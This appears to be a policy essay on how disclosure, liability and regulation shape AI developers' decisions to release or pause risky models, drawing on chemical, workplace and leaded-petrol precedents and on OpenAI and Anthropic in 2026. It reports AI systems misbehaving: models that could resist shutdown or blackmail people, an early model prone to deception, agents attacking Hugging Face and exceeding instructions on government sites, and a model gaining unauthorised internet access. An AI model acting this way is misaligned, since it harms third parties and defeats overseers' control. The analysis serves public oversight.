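Since 1987, larger American factories have had to report every year how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. A factory can face fines for failing to report, but the inventory itself doesn't require it to release less. Reported releases have fallen since the inventory began, and many people credit the publicity.

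Some of the reported fall may not be real. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air pollution that plants reported with readings from the agency's own monitors, and found that large reported reductions were not always matched by similar reductions in the readings. Releases can also fall because a factory is making less, so *Are toxics release inventory reductions real?* (1998) surveyed facilities by telephone about what had changed.

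Other laws may have caused part of the real reductions. Bui studied petroleum refineries and compared states with different rules on toxic chemicals. She concluded that publicity may have contributed to the fall in reported releases but was not the only cause.

Self-reported figures can also make pollution look worse than it is. ProPublica sent a reporter to Portland to investigate a hot spot of cancer-causing air in the agency's data, but it turned out not to exist. The figures had been on the agency's website without causing a public outcry, and published data, accurate or not, does little if nobody reads it.

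The evidence is better for publicity about workplace safety. In 2009, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator, began issuing press releases about workplaces it fined roughly $40,000 or more. It did not announce the cutoff, so workplaces fined just above and just below it should have been similar in most respects except the publicity.

In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used the cutoff to measure how press releases about one workplace affected others. According to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), violations at similar workplaces within about three miles fell by 73%. An inspection typically reduces later violations at the same workplace by less, 48%. Johnson estimated that one press release improved compliance as much as 210 inspections would.

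Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2022), a later presentation, shows that the benefit extended up to 50 kilometres away and was larger where local newspapers were strong. Injuries also fell, so employers were doing more than keeping tidier records.

Workplaces improved only in areas where unions were strong. Johnson explains that bad publicity helps workers demand safer conditions, but only if they have bargaining power. People who might suffer from an AI-assisted attack have no similar power over the developer, since many of them are neither its staff nor its customers. The developer's own researchers come closest to having the power of unionised workers, because rivals would gladly hire them.

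The press releases also differ from most AI safety reports because a regulator wrote them and named companies that had broken the law. AI developers usually write their own reports and don't accuse anyone in them.

### What Anthropic's prospectus warns investors about

In Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus, 93 of the 335 pages cover risks to investors. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warned that advanced AI systems without enough safeguards and oversight could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also said that AI might progress too fast for the company to evaluate and safeguard new models.

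CBS News reports further warnings that models could resist being shut down, or blackmail people to avoid it. Anthropic also plans to use its models to help build their successors, which could inherit flaws that are hard to detect.

The risk section of Anthropic's prospectus had about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to a chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). But the risk section for Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, had 50,400. The length of these sections therefore partly reflects lawyers' habits and is a poor measure of danger.

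American law requires companies to tell investors about their main risks. People who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the prospectus contains an important falsehood or omission, usually without having to prove that the company meant to mislead them. A clear warning makes such a suit harder to win, so a company's lawyers have little reason to leave a risk out. However, courts have let investors sue companies that described something as a possibility when it had already happened.

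If an Anthropic model caused a catastrophe and the share price halved, investors the company had warned of the risk would have a weak claim that it misled them. The warning would not give the company the same defence against the victims, who had bought nothing from it. Victims might even use the warning as evidence that Anthropic knew of the danger, though a general warning about advanced AI would be weaker evidence than a test of a particular model.

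The State of AI argues that the prospectus made Anthropic's warnings more serious. For years, talking about existential risk had set the company apart from its rivals at little risk to itself, but it can be sued over what it says in a prospectus. This legal risk is a good reason to trust its reassurances more, but a weaker reason to give its warnings more weight, because investors rarely sue a company over a danger that never materialises.

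thezvi has the opposite complaint. He thinks Anthropic played down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating the problem of controlling AI as fairly ordinary. Both readings are consistent with what a prospectus is for. Anthropic repeatedly explained why a risk "could adversely affect our business", because investors need to know how it might cost them money. The passages about humanity sit in a document whose readers are deciding whether to buy shares.

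The risk factors do not commit Anthropic to withholding any model. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic admits it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and may get them wrong. Investors who read this had little reason to demand more caution, since they would share the profits from a release while outsiders could bear most of the harm.

### From a test result to a release

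A safety framework goes further than disclosure because the developer says in advance what it will do if a test result is dangerous. When a model reaches a threshold, the developer usually has to add safeguards before releasing it. The developer has to withhold the model only if the safeguards are not ready or do not work well enough.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, for example, one threshold in its framework covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain biological weapons and use them. If Anthropic could not rule out that a model had reached this threshold, it had to apply stricter safeguards.

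Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a test in which people spent up to two days writing a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet averaged 25%, those who also had the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and those who also had a version of Opus 4 without safeguards averaged 63%. The margins of error were between 11 and 13 percentage points, and someone with a good written plan would still be far from having a working weapon.

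Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4 might have crossed the threshold, though it had not confirmed this. It released the model with the stricter safeguards, including filters that block dangerous conversations as they happen and better security against theft of the model. It released Claude Sonnet 4 the same day without these safeguards.

The finding therefore changed how Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, but not whether it did. That can be sensible. Suppose would-be attackers have a 1% chance of success on their own and a 2.5% chance with the model's help. If the filters stop 95% of them from getting help, their average chance is about 1.08%, so most of the added danger is gone. But if determined attackers can keep trying until they get past the filters, their chance rises towards 2.5%. Whether the release was justified therefore depends much more on how well the filters work than on the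 test that triggered them.

Another finding in the same system card led Anthropic to change the model itself. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found an early version of Claude Opus 4 so prone to deception that Apollo advised against releasing it. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version.

### Scrutiny and routine

Without the system card, outsiders would not have known that the model had more than doubled the test scores, and biologists could not have argued over what that meant. Other developers can copy a published test or learn from its mistakes. Viscusi's experiment suggests that some developers would stop looking for such findings if courts or journalists punished them mainly for publishing, though in some places the law now requires them to publish.

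Critics worry that the process makes dangerous releases routine. The developer chooses the threshold, usually runs most of the tests, interprets the results and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Once it has released a model with the new safeguards and nothing terrible has happened, it may treat the same test result on the next model as a formality.

Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, NASA engineers repeatedly found that hot gas had damaged the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, and they recorded and reviewed the damage. In 1985, NASA formally restricted launches because of it, but a manager waived the restriction before every later flight. In January 1986, a seal failed and seven astronauts died. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision to launch, concluded that the managers had mostly followed their own rules and that each successful flight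 had made the damage seem more acceptable, a process she called the normalisation of deviance.

AI developers' thresholds could have the same problem, and no developer has given outsiders as long a record to judge as the shuttle programme did. One test is whether a developer has said in advance what result would make it hold a model back. Anthropic's old framework did this in principle by requiring a delay if the safeguards were not ready. But the company chose when to finish the model and could prepare the safeguards beforehand, so outsiders saw no delay and could not tell whether the company would have followed the rule.

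A stricter framework would set a pass mark for the safeguards as well as for the model. A developer could bind itself to a measurement it did not control by promising, before testing, to give outside experts a set number of hours to defeat the filters, delay the release if they succeeded, and let them publish the result without its permission.

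## Weak or late regulation: why permission to continue is the default

A developer can promise to withhold a model if outsiders defeat its safeguards, but it can also withdraw that promise. A government can impose the same rule on every developer, but whether it does depends largely on what the law allows while nobody knows how dangerous something is.

What lawyers call the regulatory default determines whether an activity can continue until someone shows that it is harmful (a permissive default) or must wait until someone shows that it is acceptable (a precautionary default). The United States has mostly been permissive about chemicals and precautionary about medicines, which a company cannot sell until the Food and Drug Administration approves them.

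### Who gains from delay

Suppose a product brings society $50m of benefits a year, with a 20% chance that it also does $200m of harm a year, and a regulator needs five years to find out whether it does. If sales continue in the meantime, the expected harm is $40m a year, which is less than the benefit, so a permissive default is better. If the chance of harm were 30%, the expected harm would be $60m a year and it would be better to wait.

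The default also affects how long the review takes. A maker that can keep selling during the review profits from every month of delay and has little reason to pay for research that might end those sales. If it has to wait for approval, it loses money each month and hurries to supply evidence, though it will prefer evidence in its own favour.

Regulation can also change an organisation's decision without changing the default. The firm that skipped a $60m precaution because it expected to pay only about $19m for the harm would change its mind if it also expected to pay at least $41m in fines. The fine would have to be at least $82m if the regulator catches half of all offenders, and at least $820m if it catches one in twenty.

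When the cost of a precaution, c, is mainly sales lost to a delay, a regulator's power to block the product lowers c. If the regulator would stop an unsafe product anyway, the firm loses those sales whether or not it waits, so waiting costs it little extra. A rule that also binds rivals lowers c further, because fewer customers can switch to them.

### Chemicals already on the market

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let companies keep making some 60,000 chemicals already in use without showing that they were safe, an exemption known as grandfathering. PFOA was one of them, and Shapira and Zingales note that DuPont helped to shape the law.

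To restrict an older chemical, the EPA had to show that the chemical posed an unreasonable risk and then choose the least burdensome remedy. In 1989, after ten years of work, the agency banned most uses of asbestos, a proven cause of cancer. A federal court overturned most of the ban in 1991, partly because the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail. For the next 25 years, the EPA almost never used its power to restrict older chemicals.

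Until 2016, a company could start producing even a new chemical 90 days after notifying the EPA, unless the agency intervened. Congress then required the agency to reach a decision on each new chemical before production starts. For older chemicals, Congress dropped the "least burdensome" test and set deadlines for reviewing the most worrying ones, but companies can usually keep selling them during the review. In 2024, the EPA finally banned the last type of asbestos that American companies still imported.

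Exemptions for existing products have a practical purpose, since no agency could have tested 60,000 chemicals at once, and factories had invested under the old rules. But the exemptions can protect a more dangerous product, because a company must satisfy the regulator before selling a safer substitute, while the existing chemical stays on sale.

Shapira and Zingales argue that relying on companies' own reports, as the 1976 Act did, gives the maker of a very profitable chemical a reason to hide what it knows and avoid further tests. Heavier penalties could strengthen that incentive, because the company would have more to lose by telling the truth. They suggest letting insiders sue on the government's behalf under *qui tam*, an arrangement in which the insider usually keeps part of the money recovered. This would raise d, the chance that the company has to pay.

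### What governments stand to lose

Governments may prefer to let AI deployment continue by default because they also benefit from it. They tax the profits, want the jobs, and worry that a rival country will get ahead. According to AP, Donald Trump sees AI as critical to global competition and as an engine of the American stock market.

The technology trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600bn by 2035, including $561bn in extra tax revenue from faster adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions, and CCIA's members would gain from the policy. Still, a finance ministry that expected even a tenth of that benefit would have a reason to oppose delays to adoption.

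In February 2026, the White House told the leader of Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill that would have made large frontier AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill had passed a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate. Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, later defeated a sitting state senator in a primary by more than two to one.

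Voters can push for regulation. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In an exit poll after the November 2026 elections, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

### What inspections and fines achieve

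A rule changes little if companies expect nobody to enforce it, whether or not it lets them keep a system running by default. The best evidence on enforcement comes from workplace safety, because American inspectors choose some of the workplaces they visit at random.

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, though the true fall in injuries could plausibly have been as small as 2%. Inspected firms showed no sign of losing jobs or sales, or of being more likely to close.

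The US Department of Labor's review, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, rated the study's evidence only "moderate". The researchers did not know which firms had been in the draw but not picked, so they built a matched comparison group. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes the comparison more convincing.

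Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) later studied a national programme that assigned some workplace safety inspections at random, in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, 9% of those that would otherwise have happened. Inspectors could have prevented up to twice as many by choosing workplaces more carefully. The programme already focused on workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, so inspecting an ordinary workplace would probably prevent fewer injuries.

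Gray and Shimshack (2011) reviewed pollution research in *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement* and found that enforcement against one plant reduced later violations both there and at other plants. It also cut total emissions, so the improvement was not limited to paperwork.

Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that one additional fine for water pollution reduced violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. They attribute this to the regulator gaining a reputation among other plants for being willing to punish. Regulators do not choose whom to fine at random, so the causal evidence is weaker than for workplace inspections.

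An earlier version of the research, Shimshack and Ward (2002), found that inspections had only a weak effect and that measures milder than fines had much less effect than fines. Water polluters in the United States have to measure and report their own discharges, so the regulator may learn little new from an inspection. But an inspection may be the only way for a regulator to find out that a factory has an unguarded machine.

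Insurance can reach every workplace, including those an inspector never visits. American employers pay for workers' injuries without anyone having to prove fault, which brings the chance of having to pay close to certainty, and large employers' premiums closely follow their own injury records. Viscusi and Moore (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, estimated that workplace death rates would be more than 20% higher without this system. Because they were estimating what would happen if a national system disappeared, their figure is less certain than a comparison of inspected and uninspected workplaces.

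Small firms' premiums depend much less on their own injuries, which weakens the incentive to prevent them. When British Columbia began to link premiums to each employer's claims in 1986, minor claims became less frequent, but the cost of most types of claim did not fall.

### How the United States removed lead from petrol

Leaded petrol is a known hazard that a government ended on a schedule. American refiners began adding lead in the 1920s as a cheap way to stop engines knocking. *Ethyl lead gas history* describes lead poisoning as an occupational disease familiar since Roman times, and several workers at a New Jersey refinery died in 1924 after exposure to the new additive, though Newell and Rogers (2003), in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, write that people were ignorant of the dangers. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers found further evidence that lead from exhausts was lowering children's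 IQ and raising adults' blood pressure.

The first push to remove lead from petrol came from efforts to reduce smog. Car makers fitted catalytic converters to new cars from the 1975 model year, and because lead destroys the converters, the EPA required petrol stations to offer unleaded fuel. Limits on how much lead refiners could use came later.

| From | Limit for large refiners, in grams of lead per gallon |
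|---|---|
| October 1979 | 0.8, averaged over all petrol, then 0.5 a year later |
| Late 1982 | 1.1, in leaded petrol only |
| July 1985 | 0.5, in leaded petrol only |
| January 1986 | 0.1, in leaded petrol only |
| 1996 | Complete ban |

The 1982 limit looks looser but was stricter, because refiners could no longer offset heavily leaded petrol by selling more of the unleaded kind.

The EPA had planned to start limiting lead in petrol in 1975 but postponed the limits for four years. In 1981, the Reagan administration considered relaxing them. Most refiners initially supported that, but some of the larger ones changed sides. They had already paid for equipment that made high-octane petrol without lead, so weaker rules would have helped competitors that had not. Loeb adds in *Leading the Charge* that public opinion was firmly against deregulation.

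Small refiners still faced high costs, so the EPA let refiners trade lead allowances. Suppose two refiners each made 100 million gallons of leaded petrol under the limit of 1.1 grams per gallon. A modern refiner that used only 0.6 grams could sell its unused allowance to an older one, which could then use 1.6 grams. Total lead would be the same, and the older refiner would have time to invest. From 1985, refiners could also save allowances for later.

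The 1982 rule fell short. EPA (1985) reported that 16% of vehicles that needed unleaded petrol were running on leaded, and that it expected lead use in 1988 to be 67% higher than it had predicted. In response, the agency cut the lead limit by about 90% in ten months. It estimated that this would prevent almost a million cases of high blood lead by 1992 and save about $6bn in car repairs, pollution and medical costs.

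Removing lead from petrol also cost drivers less than some economists had feared. The campaign group Probe International (2011) calculates that unleaded cost about two US cents a litre more than leaded in North America, half the difference Canadian economists had forecast. Newell and Rogers conclude that trading saved hundreds of millions of dollars, though it probably also increased violations. EPA's *Prohibition on Gasoline Containing Lead or Lead Additives* credits the gradual schedule, the trading and "aggressive enforcement".

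Cost alone cannot explain why lead was phased out while PFOA stayed, since DuPont could have run an incinerator for $1m a year. Public researchers produced much of the health evidence on lead, whereas DuPont controlled most of the information about PFOA in its neighbours' water. The EPA could express its lead rule as one number, which refiners reported every quarter. The rule also covered the whole industry, so no refiner lost customers by complying, and some powerful companies stood to gain from it. Because these conditions occurred together, we cannot tell from this case which mattered most. Even with these advantages, the complete ban came more than 70 years after the refinery deaths.

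### Europe's powers over AI models

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful ones have to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but they can still release models without first getting permission. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that regulators therefore have to consider when a model came out as well as who made it. This grace period resembles the exemption for old chemicals, except that it is temporary.

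The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15m (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September, a spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

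So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set, on safety and security, went to some of the most advanced developers, and another, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the supervision before then as very cooperative.

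*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, how these affected the EU and what they had changed afterwards. By early December, the Commission had not announced a fine or a restriction on any frontier model. The newsletter also summarises an open letter that urges the Commission to use its stronger powers and points out that the strictest duties rely on what developers declare about themselves.

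Four months is a short time to judge a regulator, but if Shimshack and Ward's results on water pollution apply here, letters will change companies' behaviour much less than a fine would. A fine of 3% of annual turnover would be about $2bn at Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, less than the $4bn to $13bn of sales that a three-month delay might cost it if rivals took some of its customers. Only the power to restrict sales could outweigh such a loss.

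cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports a warning from Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's head of technology policy, that competition was pushing companies to release products without enough testing. She also said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. The EU's AI Act does not go that far, because it lets a developer document a danger, add safeguards and proceed.

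From 2 December 2026, companies may not sell AI systems in the EU that make sexual images of people without their consent, and the highest fine is 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). As with the ban on leaded petrol, it is clear what is banned, and society can easily do without the product. General-purpose models are harder to regulate this way because the same model can help both a student and an attacker.

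### American states and the September accord

California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state (usually within 15 days) and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Neither law requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. The reports could help officials trace harm to a developer, but California's fines are capped at $1m per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter.

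Since August 2025, Illinois has barred companies from offering therapy by AI, though licensed therapists may use AI for some supporting tasks. The ban sets a precautionary default for one service but does not restrict the underlying models.

Colorado weakened its AI law before the main duties took effect. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that xAI and the Justice Department sued over the 2024 law, and that in May 2026 the governor signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. A privacy group says the replacement removed many of the safety and testing requirements. The federal government has also tried to discourage state laws by executive order, but only Congress can pass a statute that overrides them.

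The White House accord of September 2026 is legally weaker still. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia agreed to internal and external safety audits, and Trump has encouraged what AP calls "self-policing". A company that ignores the accord pays no fine, so the accord does not reliably change any term in the calculation. Audits could still matter if an auditor's written warning later helped a victim prove that the company knew of a danger, or if the company acted on the warning to protect its reputation.

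### Bills that would let the government block a model

Congress had passed none of the main proposals by early December 2026. Some are bills on who can sue, which would raise d, and several others would let the government stop a model.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model, and when | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary, if a model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" | Lowers c in an emergency; audits and incident reports raise d |
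| Senate draft | The government, if it judges an advanced model unsafe; the developer could go to court | Lowers c; a legal duty to prevent catastrophes could raise d |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Homeland Security Department, after a serious incident | Reduces the harm itself (L); fines add to the bill |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request, for very large and near-term dangers | Lowers c only for those dangers; outside reviews raise d |
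| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress itself, by banning the release of superintelligence | Takes the decision away from the developer |

Only the last of these clearly reverses the default. Crowell & Moring report that it would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed. The others mostly let developers proceed unless the government intervenes, so they depend on officials finding the danger in time. "Imminent" is also a demanding standard, and Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 might help people make biological weapons, for example, would probably not have met it.

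Anthropic's draft bill sets the threshold at a foreseeable risk of more than $1bn of damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no disclosed incident has caused that much harm. Anthropic is in a similar position to the large refiners of 1982, since it already does much of what the draft would require of its rivals. That gives it a commercial reason to support the rules, but the refiners' commercial motive did not make the limits on lead any less useful.

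The AI Kill Switch Act might not cover the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test of an unreleased OpenAI model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The fine for defying an emergency order would be up to $20m a day. Anthropic earned about $184m a day in the third quarter, so the fine alone would not make it obey, though few large companies would openly defy such an order.

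The bills also differ on state laws. The Senate draft would override them, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which draws on a Reuters report. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from adding their own duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. In November, its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, proposed keeping any stricter state law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may go ahead without her Republican co-author. A federal law that replaced stronger state rules with weaker ones could lower d while appearing to add regulation.

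Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Trump can veto their bills.

### The case against a stricter default

A precautionary default delays good products along with bad ones. If a model would speed up the search for new medicines, some patients will die because of a delay, and nobody will be able to identify them. Regulators know the public will blame them for approving something dangerous but rarely for holding back something useful, so they may wait too long. The finding that safety inspections caused no detectable job losses does little to ease this concern, because an inspected workplace stays open while a delayed product can't be used.

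Strict rules can also keep out small firms. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, argues that inconsistent state laws cost small businesses the most and may lead some services to leave a state. Small refiners had the same problem with lead rules. Most of the AI proposals try to avoid it by covering only the largest developers. The AI Kill Switch Act, for instance, applies only to systems that cost more than $100m to train, and to operators that earned at least $500m from them in the previous year. This protects start-ups, but it also exempts a small firm with a dangerous model, and that firm may be the least able to pay for the harm.

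A developer could also train its models in a country with weaker rules, or Europeans could turn to a less careful company's model if a more careful company stayed out of Europe. The EU reduces the first problem by regulating every model sold in Europe, wherever its developer is based, and Arab 48 reports that Chinese companies were among those that received the EU's requests. The EU can do much less about models that people download and run themselves.

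Regulating slowly has drawbacks too. Fiefia, the Utah legislator, objected to a proposal to suspend state AI laws for three years because "three years is a lifetime in AI". When deployment is allowed by default, developers can use that time to win customers, sign contracts and build revenue, all of which make it more expensive to stop them later.

A compromise would apply the precautionary default only to the most capable models and give the regulator a deadline. If the regulator had 90 days to object, the release of a safe model would be delayed by at most three months. Under the 1976 chemicals law, which worked in much the same way for new products, companies could go ahead whenever the EPA did not act in time. A deadline therefore protects the public only if the regulator has enough staff and access to test a model before the deadline passes.

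## Testing the explanations on the releases and pauses of 2026

During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released models they had described as dangerous, and they also paused some of their work. Each company published dated accounts of its decisions, so outsiders can compare the incentives with what the companies actually did. The comparison is rough, because there are only four cases and the companies chose what to reveal.

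### Predictions that could fail

If a company keeps deploying a risky system because liability is late or uncertain, it should stop when harm is immediate and traceable, because it then expects to pay soon. If the limit on what it can pay also matters, the company should worry less about a catastrophe than the size of the harm warrants. It would count against this explanation if a company ignored an attack that others had traced to it, or stopped work over a danger that had not yet hurt anyone.

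If a company keeps deploying risky systems for the revenue, we would expect it to interrupt its highest-earning products as little as possible, stopping unsold research first and its main product last. Withdrawing a popular model would therefore count against this explanation.

If competition is why a company keeps deploying AI systems despite documented risks, it will pause only when its rivals pause too or when it is well ahead. Pausing alone with a rival close behind would be evidence against this explanation, but a pause of a week or two is weak evidence because few customers would notice it.

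The cases cannot test subsidised insurance as an explanation, because neither company has much cover. They also provide little evidence about regulation. Neither company mentioned a government order when it explained its pauses, as one would expect where the law lets developers continue by default.

Two other explanations don't depend on these incentives. Managers may have judged that the benefits of continuing exceeded the risks. If so, we would expect them to restrict the most dangerous uses, resume when safeguards improve, and act on dangers that outsiders don't know about. Or managers may have expected to gain from looking careful, perhaps before selling shares. If so, we would expect their caution to be public and to follow bad publicity. An expensive precaution that nobody outside could see would be evidence against this explanation.

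| Decision | What stopped | For how long | Did sales stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Parts of the model's development and release | "Several weeks" before the release | No, but Astra arrived later |
| OpenAI's first pause, July and August | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks, but until 28 August for one large training run | No |
| OpenAI's second pause, September | Training and testing of its most capable models, and their use with tools | Until 1 October, six days after the announcement | Apparently not |
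| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, late September | A release planned for October | Until a replacement in mid-November | No, but the update arrived later |
| Anthropic's halts, summer | Outside hacking tests, some of its own, and riskier training | Several weeks, with some training still on hold on 31 August | No |

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded on 1 September that it had. A model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

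OpenAI released Astra two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got it first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were due to follow within days. Only a small group of testers got the strongest hacking functions.

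OpenAI based its decision on its own tests. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on filters and monitoring to catch the requests Astra doesn't refuse.

The revenue explanation fits the release well. Most paying customers got the product quickly, and the tightest restriction applied to a function few of them need. But managers who had honestly weighed the benefits against the risks would have done the same, because the restricted function accounted for much of the danger but little of the ordinary benefit.

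OpenAI also accepted some inconvenience for paying customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company warned its safeguards might block legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. A company that cared only about that quarter's sales would have been less willing to risk this, although a major attack using Astra would have hurt later sales.

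Liability is harder to judge as an explanation, because Astra had no known victims when OpenAI released it. An attack on critical systems could do more damage than OpenAI could pay for, so the cap on its liability should have weakened its caution about the functions it restricted most. OpenAI clearly remained cautious about them, but the cap may have made it less so.

Competition did not stop OpenAI from delaying a release, even though its main rival was close. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as "locked in a heated battle" for business customers. But less than four weeks passed between OpenAI's first warning and the release, and the company has not published its original release date. If the safeguards took no longer than the work it had to do anyway, OpenAI may have lost almost nothing by delaying.

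Concern for its reputation could have pushed OpenAI either way. Announcing that Astra was dangerous showed that the company was being careful, but it also advertised how powerful the product was.

### OpenAI's two training pauses

The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents also hit four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results, on the latest models it intended to sell. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described the pause as lasting two weeks. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, and some smaller experiments were still waiting on 1 September.

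OpenAI had earlier warning signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company's investigation also found that its training may have rewarded some of the behaviour behind the attack. The work continued despite the warning signs and stopped only after an attack that others could see. This is the pattern liability should produce, since the harm was immediate and OpenAI was quickly identified as its source.

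However, pausing does not reduce the bill for damage already done. The attack should have changed a purely financial decision only if it made another attack seem more likely, or made OpenAI more likely to have to pay for one. Managers who cared about the victims but had underestimated the danger would also have changed their minds. OpenAI's second reason for the pause was Astra's test results, and Astra had not yet hurt anyone.

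The September pause is harder to explain by liability. A research model gained internet access it should not have had, and OpenAI contained the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). No victim is known, yet OpenAI stopped training its most capable models.

Concern for reputation better explains OpenAI's pause in training its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the pause came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching federal websites. Lawmakers were already pressing developers to slow down. But a near miss is also a sensible reason to stop, and OpenAI may have paused before it told the public.

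OpenAI kept selling its existing models in both cases. Fortune reports that work on customer-facing products continued in August. The September statement was broader. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that it covered "tool-based use" of the most capable models. If that had included customers' agents, OpenAI would have interrupted a product it was selling, but Condon and The Straits Times describe only a pause in training.

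This fits the revenue explanation, but there was also a safety reason to keep selling. OpenAI says the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented the July attack. If that is true, stopping sales would have achieved little. OpenAI bases this claim on its own tests, which it ran after the attack.

The pauses had costs. OpenAI wrote that its new security rules had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. If a company spent $500m on computing for such work, monitoring would add about $100m. Unlike the cost of a pause, this cost would continue as long as the company kept monitoring.

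OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*, the newsletter that carried the announcement, also reported that the company had joined a data-centre project of about eight gigawatts in Ohio. A two-week pause is compatible with a project that takes years to build, but payments for the project could make a long pause more expensive later.

OpenAI and Anthropic paused at about the same time in August, though there is no public sign that they agreed to. In September, OpenAI seems to have paused alone for six days. This counts only slightly against competition as an explanation, because that is too short for many customers to leave.

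OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It did not say what would justify that confidence, so outsiders could not check whether it had met its condition. It resumed on 1 October, after cutting off internet access and setting teams of agents to look for weaknesses in its defences.

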